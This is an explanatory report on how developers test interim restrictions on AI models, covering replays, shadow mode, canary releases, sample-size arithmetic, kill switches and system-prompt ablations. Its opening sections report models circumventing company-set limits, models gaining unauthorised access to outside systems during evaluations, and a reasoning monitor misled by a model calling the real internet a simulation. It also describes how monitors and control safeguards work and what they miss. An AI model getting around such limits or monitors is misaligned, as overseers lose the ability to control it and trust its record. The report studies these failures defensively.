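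### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a case in which the company restricted a model, replayed past failures with new safeguards, and then partly lifted the restriction. The model was for internal use, could work alone for very long periods, and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI reports that earlier models had stopped when they reached a technical limit, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got around limits the company had set. Evaluations before deployment had missed this behaviour, but staff noticed it because internal use was limited and monitored.

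OpenAI paused internal access and built new evaluations from the failures. It trained the model to retain instructions better during long sessions and gave users more ways to inspect what the model had done. The main new safeguard was a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alert was a false alarm.

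To test the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of past internal deployments in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. The company then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

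OpenAI hasn't published how many deployments it replayed, what share of misaligned actions it caught before and after, or how many times it ran each case, so "considerably more" could mean a rise from 20% to 50% or from 60% to 95%. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it replayed the original model or the retrained one. If it used the retrained one, better training may have contributed to the result.

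OpenAI cautions in a footnote that a replayed session may not lead to the same misaligned action every time, because the model behaves partly at random and the rebuilt environment is imperfect. If a replay ends without a harmful action, the safeguards could have worked, or the model could have never attempted one. To tell which happened, the developer has to count attempts as well as completed actions.

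The severity ratings also deserve some caution. One of the misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, but it timed out and did nothing. A rating based on what the command could have done might have been higher.

In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises the pause but objects that the safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts and don't remove its motive for making them. He had hoped to read that the model now rarely tried. He thinks OpenAI resumed use because it could contain the model, when the model needed to be corrected. OpenAI did retrain the model and says that better results on the incident-based evaluations led to safer behaviour in use, but it gives no figures for how often the model still tries.

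OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative and later tuned it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It says this didn't weaken the protection, but it hasn't published the number of interruptions before or after. The model had misbehaved in all of the replayed deployments, so they could reveal little about interruptions to ordinary work. OpenAI doesn't mention replaying a matching set of ordinary sessions, which might have exposed the unnecessary interruptions before staff ran into them.

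Anthropic took similar steps after three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused such evaluations, built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, and then resumed them. Anthropic later checked which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents. Its new live monitors caught them reliably, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two. Another monitor, which examines the model's reasoning afterwards, missed one incident because the reasoning described the real internet as a simulation and the monitor accepted this. The classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5 against cyber misuse would have blocked all three. However, three successes are compatible with a miss rate as high as 63%.

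Anthropic also rebuilt parts of the incidents as evaluations that it can run on any model. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. A developer could use such an evaluation to check whether the older model it plans to restore has the same fault.

### What a replay cannot show

A replay becomes less realistic as soon as the restriction blocks something. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes "mock" replay, which feeds the agent the tool results from the original session, from "live" replay, which lets it act on current systems. Mock replay is safe and repeatable, but it works only while the agent follows roughly the same path. After a block, the agent may try an action that has no recorded result. Auto mode, for example, tells Claude to look for a safer route, and hands control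 to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Scoring each recorded action separately can't show whether the agent's next attempt would be safer than the blocked one.

Replaying recorded sessions with live tools could cause the harm that the restriction is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses in recorded coding sessions. They tested this simulator with and without four aids: the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A separate model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

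Users also react to restrictions. Someone whose harmless request is refused may reword it, split it into parts or give up, while someone with bad intentions may keep rewording until the filter lets the request through. Williams and colleagues regenerated only one reply per conversation, so their method doesn't capture these reactions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that sending requests to a different model can change which tasks people submit, and recommends checking results on traffic from a later period that the designers haven't used. Such a check can detect a general change in what people ask for, but if those users weren't subject to the restriction, their requests don't show how people respond to it. A developer can observe those responses only on live traffic, for example with a canary release.

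Privacy rules exclude some of the most useful records. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts and requests sent through the API, and for technical reasons they also left out conversations with attached files. A restriction could pass a test on the remaining traffic and still break a customer's software, because the sample contains no requests from such software. Customers could catch some of these failures by running the restriction against their own test cases.

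Rare states are also hard to capture. A fault may appear only after hours of work, or when a tool fails at a particular moment. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of 1 million. When Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for incidents like its own, it found no others as serious as the four it already knew about. A random sample of ordinary size would almost certainly include none of those four, so the developer has to add rebuilt incidents and deliberate attacks by hand.

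## Testing a restriction on live traffic

Live traffic includes much of what a replay leaves out, such as requests from customers' software and the reactions of people whose questions the model refuses. Testing on it also puts real users at risk if the restriction has a fault. Developers reduce that risk by first running the restriction without enforcing it (shadow mode), then enforcing it for a small share of users (a canary release), and then extending it in stages. In an emergency, they may shorten or skip some of these steps.

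### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the system applies the restriction to live requests and logs what it would have done, but users get their normal answers. A useful log entry contains the decision, the score behind it, the version of the restriction, the type of customer and the answer the user received. The restriction's mistakes don't affect users during this stage, but the original fault still affects everyone, so a longer test leaves them exposed to it for longer.

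*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a shadow test in which Anthropic ran a set of classifiers on production traffic to see how often they would intervene. The classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They flagged 0.05% of the traffic, or one request in 2,000. The paper's abstract calls this a refusal rate, although the classifiers refused nothing during the test. The previous generation's figure was 0.38%, which Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes as extra refusals of harmless questions that frustrated users.

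A flag rate alone doesn't show how many flags are false positives, so staff have to read a sample of the flagged requests. Counting every flag in a long conversation can also exaggerate the number of blocks, because a user whose second message was blocked might never have sent the next ten. It is safer to count conversations with at least one flag.

Shadow mode works well for restrictions that involve a decision about each request or customer, such as a filter, a rerouting rule or a usage cap. A new line in the system prompt affects the answer itself, so the developer has to generate a second answer to see its effect. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers who run online services, calls a similar technique traffic teeing. The system copies each request to a test version, sends the user the normal answer, and keeps the test version's answer only for comparison.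 Answering the copied requests takes extra computing power. As with a live replay, the test version must not take real actions, or it could book a user's flight twice.

Running a suspension in shadow mode isn't useful, because it would block every request. Usage records can show which customers would lose service, but not whether their fallbacks work.

### Canary release

In a canary release, the developer restricts a share of traffic, called the canary, and compares it with similar unrestricted traffic, called the control. In Google's example, a faulty software release fails on 20% of the requests it handles, but releasing it to only 5% of traffic limits the failures to 1% of all requests. Staff watching only the total might not notice a rise that small, so they have to monitor the canary and the control separately.

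The restricted and unrestricted versions should run at the same time. Google warns against comparing a service before and after a change, because results can differ between a Monday and a weekend even without the change. After an AI incident, press coverage may also bring in people trying to reproduce the fault. The developer should assign each user, rather than each request, to one version. Otherwise, someone refused by the restricted version could resend the question, reach the unrestricted version and be counted as a success.

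According to *canary analysis* (2018), Google's automated system for judging canaries checks whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control, not whether the service is healthy in absolute terms. That is a weak standard for an interim restriction, because the control is a model the developer already knows is faulty. A restricted model could do better than the control and still refuse a third of questions about medicines, so the developer also needs some absolute limits.

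The developer should also decide in advance what happens when the canary crosses a limit. Ordinary software can return to the old version. At Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, each team defines the measures that count as failure, and a failed step triggers an automatic rollback, according to its *Code Orange* (2025). But automatically removing an interim restriction would return users to the faulty model. It might be better to stop expanding the restriction, keep it where it already applies and have a person decide what to do next. Alternatively, the developer could switch to a simpler restriction it has already tested.

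| Restriction | Shadow mode | Canary release |
|---|---|---|
| Filter or rerouting rule | Logs each request it would block or reroute | Shows how users respond to blocks |
| Usage cap | Logs which customers would exceed the cap | Works if each customer stays in one group |
| System prompt or setting | Needs a second answer to each request | Shows changes in answers and in users' behaviour |
| Disabled tool | Logs how often the model calls the tool | Shows which tasks fail without it |
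| Suspension of a whole model | Not useful | Tests the fallback on a small share of users |

Evidence on how much harm canary releases prevent comes mostly from the companies that use them. The navigation app Waze estimates that they can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). The estimate is for conventional software, where a failed request is easy to detect. When a language model gives bad medical advice, the request still succeeds, so a canary can miss the fault unless someone grades the answers.

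### Staged expansion

If the canary meets its limits, the developer extends the restriction to more users. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes a four-phase method from LinkedIn, which was running more than 5,000 experiments a year. In the first phase, the company exposes few users to the change, to limit the damage from an unexpected fault. In the second, it measures the effect, usually with half the users in each group. In an optional third phase, it exposes perhaps 75% of users to check whether the servers can carry the load. In an optional fourth, it keeps a small group, such as 5%, out of the change for a month or more to measure long-term effects.

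The split matters because the uncertainty of a comparison depends mostly on its smaller group. If a share *q* of users receives the change and everyone else is the control, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is 4 at an even split and about 21 when *q* is 5%. Xu and colleagues found that LinkedIn's staff spent almost as long testing changes at 5% as at 50%, typically about six days, and often waited at 5% for a clear result without getting one. If a change reduces revenue by 1%, testing it for two weeks on 10% of users loses more money than testing it for two days on 50%, and only the second test is large enough to detect the loss.

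LinkedIn advises staff to spend at least a week in the measuring phase, so that its heaviest users don't dominate the results. An interim restriction may not last that long. If a rollback takes 24 hours, as it did for GPT-4o, the developer has perhaps an hour for all the stages together and can measure only effects that appear quickly.

The third phase is worth keeping even when time is short if the restriction sends work to another model or to staff. Rerouting 1% of sensitive requests to an older model adds little to its load, but rerouting all of them might overload it. Similarly, the staff who review appeals might be able to handle those from a 1% test but not those from a full rollout.

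### How many requests a test needs

A common rule gives the number of requests needed in each group:

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

Here *p* is the normal failure rate and *d* is the smallest rise the developer wants to detect. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, derive the 16 from two conventional choices. A 5% significance level means that if the restriction has no effect, the test will still show an effect 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that the test will detect a real change of *d* in the failure rate 80% of the time.

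Suppose 1% of tasks normally fail and the developer wants to detect a rise of 0.2 percentage points. Then *n* = 16 × 0.01 × 0.99/0.002² = 39,600, so each group needs about 40,000 requests. Zhou and colleagues use the average of the two groups' failure rates for *p*, which gives about 43,500. Because *d* is squared, detecting a rise half as large takes four times as many requests. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) suggests setting *d* from earlier experiments or, if there are none, at the smallest effect that would matter in practice.

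A large service receives 40,000 requests quickly. The table assumes a hypothetical service that receives 100,000 requests a minute and sends 5% to the canary and another 5% to the control.

| Rise in failures from 1% | Requests needed per group | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points, across all requests | 39,600 | 8 minutes |
| 0.05 points, across all requests | 633,600 | 2 hours |
| 0.2 points, only in a type that makes up 1 request in 1,000 | 39,600 of that type | 5.5 days |
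| 0.2 points, only in a type that makes up 1 request in 10,000 | 39,600 of that type | 55 days |

The figures in the last two rows also apply only if the developer knows which type of request to examine. If a restriction affects only one request in 1,000 and the developer looks at the overall failure rate, the rise shrinks from 0.2 points to 0.0002 points. Detecting it would take about 40 billion requests per group, or 15 years.

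Sending more traffic through a test doesn't help detect failures that are slow to appear. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one unit of work takes, so a test of a coding assistant that works on a task for six hours should last at least six hours. Even that may be too short to show whether the restriction drives customers away, since a customer who gets slightly worse answers may take weeks to leave.

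Even the eight-minute estimate is optimistic, because requests from the same person tend to succeed or fail together, so 40,000 requests from 2,000 people contain less information than the same number from 40,000 people. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the ordinary rule gave a sample size of 1,440 sessions, while the corrected calculation gave almost 4,000. They also report a real experiment on 10% of daily traffic that needed four weeks, although the ordinary rule had given one.

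Measuring a restriction's effect on a rare harm with a canary takes a long time. If the faulty model does something dangerous in one request in 100,000, the same calculation gives about 6.4 million requests per group to confirm that a restriction has halved the rate, or 21 hours on the invented service. Replaying recorded incidents is a faster way to test this. Live tests are more useful for finding side effects, which are often more common than the original harm.

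### Stopping as soon as the result is clear

Engineers running a canary want to check the results constantly, but an ordinary significance test is valid for only one look. Each extra look is another chance to mistake random variation for an effect, so ten evenly spaced looks raise the probability of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%.

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes Netflix's solution, a sequential test that calculates a range of plausible values for each group and makes the ranges wide enough to remain valid however often anyone checks the results. The test reports a difference once the ranges no longer overlap. It also stops once it can rule out any difference large enough to matter, so a harmless change doesn't have to wait indefinitely. However, small differences take longer to confirm than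 they would with a single check.

Netflix's test took 11 seconds to detect a bug that prevented films from playing, and 65 seconds to detect an increase in the time films took to start. The company's earlier method would have needed 30 minutes or more. The test compares the whole distribution of waiting times because a few long delays barely change the average. For example, a filter that delays one answer in 200 by 20 seconds adds only a tenth of a second to the average.

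Lindon and colleagues point out that the test takes longer when data arrive slowly, as they do from rarely used devices. Developers can shorten it somewhat by adjusting for what they already know about each user or device. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) found that this adjustment shortened canary tests on data from a streaming service.

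### Measures that reveal side effects

The most direct measure of a side effect is whether users complete their tasks. For a coding assistant, the developer can check whether the program runs and whether the user keeps it. For open conversation, graders can blindly score a random sample of sessions from both groups, as in a replay test.

Other measures are quicker to collect but harder to interpret. Retries may rise because people are rewording harmless questions or because attackers are looking for a way around the restriction. A session may end early because the user gave up or because they got a good answer at once, so the developer should look separately at sessions that end just after a refusal. The number of requests sent to a fallback shows how much traffic the restriction affects, but the developer also has to check whether the fallback completed the tasks.

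Appeals and support contacts often identify the exact request that went wrong, but they can arrive days later, and they undercount the problem because most people don't complain. A business customer may send only one message about a failure that affects thousands of its users.

Google recommends using no more than about a dozen measures for a canary, ranked by how well they reflect problems that users notice. For the first stage, it prefers obvious signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests. It also warns against measures that cover a longer period than the canary itself. In a 30-minute canary, a count of errors over the past hour would include errors from before the canary began.

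The developer should then split the results by user group and language. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard exam set and 26% of those in a harder set. A service with few chemists could therefore have a low overall rate of wrongful blocks while blocking about a quarter of the difficult questions they ask. The overall rate could also hide a high rate in one language, especially if the developer tuned the filter mainly on English examples.

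Splitting the results by group makes false alarms more likely. If a developer tests 20 groups separately at the 5% level, it should expect about one false alarm even if the restriction does nothing. It can repeat the comparison on new traffic for any group that looks worse, before concluding that the harm is real.

Thumbs-up ratings are not enough to judge a restriction, because they only measure whether the people who chose to rate an answer liked it. Users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o, so a restriction that made the model less flattering might lower its ratings, and a developer relying on them could remove a restriction that works. The developer could also keep a filter that should be removed. If people whose requests it blocks leave without rating anything, the average rating of the remaining answers may not change.

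### The ethics of a comparison group

When a developer tests an interim restriction, the control group gets a model that the developer knows to be harmful, whereas the control group in an ordinary A/B test gets a product that the company believes is sound. People given the harmful model usually aren't told. If it encourages impulsive decisions, some of them may make decisions that they wouldn't have made with the restriction.

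The argument for leaving a comparison group unrestricted is that the restriction may also do harm. Until the developer tests it, nobody knows how many people it will cut off from useful help, and applying it to everyone would put them all at that risk. The argument is strongest when the fault is mild and the restriction is broad. It fails when the fault could cause irreversible harm, such as by helping someone build a weapon.

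Testing a restriction on a small share of users first, as is usual, can increase the total harm. In the earlier invented example, a fault did 100 units of harm an hour and a restriction cut the total, including side effects, to 40. A one-hour canary covering 5% of users would leave the other 95% unprotected, adding 57 units of harm compared with restricting everyone immediately. The developer could instead restrict 95% of users immediately and hold back 5% for comparison. Because the restricted group is so large, about 21,000 requests from the held-back group are enough to detect the same 0.2-point rise in failures. On the invented service, that takes about four minutes and adds about 0.2 units of harm. But this arrangement exposes nearly everyone to any serious fault in the restriction, so it suits restrictions that have already passed a replay test.

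Sequential stopping also reduces the harm, because the developer can end the comparison as soon as one group is clearly worse off. The developer could also choose lower-risk groups, by starting with its own staff or excluding conversations about self-harm from the control group. Cloudflare releases software to employees first, then to customers on its free service, and then to other customers. That order protects paying customers, but free users don't necessarily face less risk, and they may have fewer alternatives. Results from a low-risk group may also not apply to the people the restriction is most meant to protect.

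Testing two restrictions against each other gives every user some protection. Half the users might get a strict filter and the other half an emergency instruction in the system prompt. The comparison shows which restriction causes fewer failed tasks, but not whether either is better than no restriction. When a fault is severe, the developer doesn't need to know that before acting, so this is probably the most defensible form of live test.

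### Rehearsing emergency switches

A restriction also depends on the switch that applies it. Two outages in 2025 show how an emergency switch, or the recovery after its use, can cause further trouble. Both involved ordinary software rather than AI models, but AI developers use similar switches to disable tools, filters and models.

The first took place at Cloudflare on 5 December 2025, when the company was updating its firewall to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw (Cloudflare, 2025). It was rolling out the main change gradually when engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing new firewall rules didn't support the change. Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off with a kill switch, which reached the whole network within seconds.

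Cloudflare had used the kill switch several times before, and staff followed the standard procedure. But they had never applied it to a rule whose action was "execute", which runs another set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule. Because of a defect that had been in the code for years, a later step then failed when it tried to read the skipped rule's results, which did not exist. Affected websites returned errors for almost every request. The outage lasted about 25 minutes, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC, and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served.

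Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) defends kill switches even after the outage, because systems will always behave in unexpected ways and operators need to be able to change them while they run. The outage is better evidence for testing a switch on every kind of component it can disable than for abandoning kill switches. A switch that has safely turned off a model's web search may not safely turn off a tool that calls other tools.

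In the Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025, the emergency switch worked but the recovery overloaded another system. Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the fault to code that checks whether requests are within a customer's quota. Google had released the code region by region from 29 May, but the rollout never ran the faulty part, which only a certain kind of policy change could trigger. When such a change arrived on 12 June with some fields blank, the checking program crashed worldwide.

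Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. The code had a "red button" to disable it, which they finished applying everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions began to recover, but in the large us-central1 region so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from. The program lacked randomised exponential backoff, in which each copy waits a random time before trying again and waits longer after each failure. Google had to limit the restarts and move some of the load elsewhere, and the region took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes to recover. Google (2025) put the whole incident at three hours in a preliminary summary.

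An AI developer could face a similar surge when it lifts a suspension, because customers' software may have been resending failed requests. A rehearsal should therefore include turning the service back on under a realistic load. It should also include sending full traffic to the fallback while the main model is off.

Rehearsals can also show whether staff can reach the switch. During Cloudflare's outages in November and December 2025, its own security systems kept some staff from the tools they needed. During a Google outage, the first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down the system that publishes them. A developer whose engineers rely on its own model to write code should check that they can still work while the model is suspended.

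Cloudflare responded by requiring staged rollouts and automatic health checks for configuration changes, holding emergency exercises more often, and making its systems "fail open" in many cases, so that a broken component lets traffic through. It argues that changing the whole network almost instantly is rarely necessary. Google also plans for its quota checks to fail open. For an AI developer, the right choice depends on the restriction. A broken usage cap should probably let requests through, but a broken filter meant to prevent help with biological weapons should block requests, and the developer needs to test that it does.

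## Changes to system prompts and settings

A developer can rewrite an instruction or change a setting faster than it can train a model or build a filter, and the change takes effect from the next request. But the change also affects requests unrelated to the fault, and its side effects can be hard to find.

### Prompts as a stopgap

In February 2025, users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction in its published system prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's chief engineer said the company removed the instruction "immediately" after people pointed it out. Adding an emergency instruction, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o in April 2025, is also an edit to the system prompt and can be just as quick.

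A prompt can also make up for a correction that comes too late for the current model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models used more and more metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the signal scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The habit then spread to answers without that personality, and some of those answers became training examples for later models.

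OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, immediately noticed its habit of mentioning goblins, and the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress it. OpenAI hasn't published how much the instruction reduced these mentions or whether it affected anything else.

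### Why the effect is hard to confine

The system prompt is part of the model's input for every answer, so the model may apply an instruction about one subject to unrelated requests. In May 2025, an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt led it to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that one user who asked about a baseball player's salary got an answer about South Africa. The behaviour stopped within a few hours.

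Emergency instructions are also often broader than the fault. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about language models, quotes the line that OpenAI added to Codex, which bans mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons "or other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. The ban covers frogs, although OpenAI had found that most of the model's mentions of frogs were legitimate. A programmer who wants playful sample data might now get none with animals in it.

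Even a small side effect can outweigh the benefit when the fault is rare. Suppose a model gives 200 faulty answers in every 100,000, and a new instruction prevents 160 of them but makes 1% of the other 99,800 answers, or 998, slightly worse. The change is worthwhile only if a faulty answer does more than about six times as much harm as a slightly worse one. An instruction that stops a model from encouraging self-harm would easily meet that condition, but one that stops it from mentioning goblins might not.

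Instructions that work well alone may also cause problems together. For example, an instruction to keep answers short leaves little room for the safety warnings that another instruction requests. Commey's experiment is an extreme example of what added instructions can do. Generic rules sharply reduced the number of acceptable answers from a small model.

Unlike a system prompt, a setting doesn't depend on the model's interpretation, but its effects are just as broad. The lower temperature that the Coalition for Secure AI suggests would also make stories and lists of ideas less varied. Some settings work only on certain models. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the release notes for Claude Code, records that an "xhigh" effort level introduced for Opus 4.7 falls back to "high" on other models. It also lists a bug that made some requests fail because the program passed the user's effort level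 to models that don't accept one. A developer who changes a setting therefore has to test it on every model that will receive it.

### The Claude Code changes of March and April 2026

In a post-mortem published on 23 April 2026, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. Businesses that called the models directly through the API were unaffected. Anthropic made all three changes to make the assistant faster or have it use fewer tokens. They were ordinary product changes, not attempts to contain an incident, but an emergency change to a prompt or setting could fail in the same ways.

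The first change lowered the default effort setting. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with high effort as the default, and the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default on 4 March and explained why in a message inside the program.

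Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at startup and an effort selector, but most users kept the medium default. The company reversed the decision on 7 April and called it "the wrong tradeoff". The episode suggests that letting users opt out of a restriction won't remove most of its side effects, because few users will change a default.

The reversal also took longer for some users than the post-mortem indicates. The changelog records that the default returned to high effort on 7 April for API customers, cloud-platform users, and Team and Enterprise plans. Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) announces the same change for individual Pro and Max subscribers about two weeks later. Max subscribers using Opus 4.6 therefore had the lower default for about seven weeks.

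On 26 March, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handled idle sessions. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit. The servers also cache a processed copy of the conversation, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. They discard this copy after a period of inactivity and must then process the whole conversation again at the next request. To reduce this reprocessing, Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour.

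A bug deleted Claude's reasoning on every later turn as well. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The deletions also prevented the servers from reusing the cache, which Anthropic thinks is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff had all failed to catch it. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce internally, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic calls idle sessions a "corner case", but Willison (2026) counted 11 open on his own computer and estimates that he writes more prompts in such sessions than in recent ones. Tests that always start a fresh session would miss a fault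 like this, so developers should also test new settings on old, long-running sessions.

The third change was a system prompt instruction that limited Opus 4.7 to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final reply, unless the task required more detail. The model writes more than its predecessor, which helps on hard problems but uses more tokens. Anthropic found no regressions in the evaluations it ran during several weeks of internal testing, and released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

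While investigating the complaints, Anthropic tested individual prompt lines on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. The company says the line, combined with other prompt changes, had hurt coding quality. It doesn't name the evaluation, give its size or say whether the 3% is in percentage points.

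A loss of that size is easy to miss. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77% takes about 2,800 runs with each prompt, by the sample-size rule used for live tests. Testing both prompts on the same tasks reduces that number, but a few dozen tasks would still be too few.

The changes were harder to find because they overlapped. Each affected different users at different times, so users reported different symptoms, and their complaints at first looked like normal variation in feedback. InfoQ reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first to editing first. The post-mortem doesn't confirm everything in her audit. Still, a developer could track a similar measure after changing a prompt, since the order of a model's actions might change before anyone can detect a difference in results.

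Customers who run the model unattended are also less likely to notice a decline. Another user quoted by InfoQ points out that people working interactively can correct a bad answer, while an automated pipeline may carry the error through three more tasks before anyone sees it. Complaints from interactive users are therefore a poor measure of the harm to customers with automated pipelines.

According to the changelog, Anthropic limited how often Claude Code retried certain failed requests on 15 April, because the retries could leave users waiting for several minutes. It reversed the limit a day later because more requests failed outright when the service was overloaded. Outright failures are easy to count, which may be why Anthropic found this side effect within a day but took weeks to act on the loss of quality from lower effort.

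The three changes show that a short instruction can pass weeks of testing and still do harm. An emergency instruction would probably get only hours of testing, so it is likely to be riskier. The three changes don't show how often this happens, because Anthropic investigated changes that users had complained about and didn't report on those that worked. They also don't show how well an instruction stops dangerous behaviour. A 3% loss that is unacceptable in exchange for shorter replies might be acceptable for a day if the instruction prevents serious harm.

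Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It has also added guidance to its CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that Claude Code loads automatically, to ensure that changes meant for one model apply only to that model. For any change that could make the assistant less capable, Anthropic will also add a waiting period and a gradual rollout. An interim restriction can't be delayed that long, but the evaluations would be ready to use in an emergency.

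### Finding the responsible line by ablation

In an ablation, developers remove one instruction at a time and measure what changes. Suppose a programming assistant's system prompt has three instructions: limit final replies to 100 words, write nothing between steps, and don't praise bad ideas. The developer added the third the day before as a stopgap. To test them, the developer runs the same tasks with the full prompt and then with each instruction removed in turn.

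| Version of the prompt | Tasks completed | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| All three lines | 76% | 10% |
| Without the length line | 80% | 10% |
| Without the notes line | 80% | 10% |
| Without the flattery line | 76% | 40% |
| Flattery line only | 80% | 10% |

The flattery line reduces flattering answers from 40% to 10% without changing the share of completed tasks. Removing either the length line or the notes line raises the completion rate by four points, and removing both raises it by the same amount. The two lines do harm only in combination, because if either is missing, the model still has somewhere to set out its reasoning. The developer therefore needs to remove only one of them.

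Removing one line at a time can also miss a fault. If the length line and the notes line were each enough to cause the whole loss, removing only one would leave the completion rate at 76%, and both would look harmless. The developer would find the problem only by removing them together. Testing every combination takes eight versions for three lines but 2,048 for 11, so with a longer prompt it is more practical to remove lines in groups and then split any group whose removal changes the completion rate.

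An ablation can detect only the effects that its evaluations measure. Anthropic's earlier tests missed the harm from its length limit. The later tests used more ablations and a broader set of evaluations, so the extra evaluations may be the main reason those tests detected the harm.

Users can test an instruction's effect by removing it themselves if the developer lets them edit the prompt. For example, OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without any prompt lines that mention goblins. A customer who suspected that those lines were affecting its work could run the same tasks with and without them.

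### The Grok incident of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). In a technical account reproduced on the website *Groks instructies*, xAI later attributed the posts to an update to code that ran before requests reached the bot, not to the underlying language model. xAI said the update, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, unexpectedly added 11 outdated instructions.

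Staff noticed the replies the next morning. They ran several ablations and other experiments to find out which instructions had caused the replies, and identified three lines. One told the bot that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. xAI says these lines sometimes led the bot to ignore its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

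At about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update, xAI disabled the bot on X because abusive use was increasing, but kept its other services running. xAI doesn't say whether it had found the responsible lines by then. Deleting a line is quick once a developer knows that the prompt is at fault, but xAI could turn off the whole bot without knowing the cause.

Before the bot returned, xAI deleted all the added instructions, including those it hadn't found to be harmful. It then tested the complete system again and simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies. This was a form of replay test. xAI hasn't published how many threads it simulated, how often it ran each one or what the results were. The company also says that it added monitoring and new checks before release.

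xAI's usual procedure already included testing the bot's system prompt against the kinds of users found on X. The harmful instructions arrived through other code, so a test of the prompt file alone would not have included them. A developer should therefore test the complete text that the model receives, including anything that other parts of the system add. The same applies to a stopgap, because another component might add an instruction that contradicts it.

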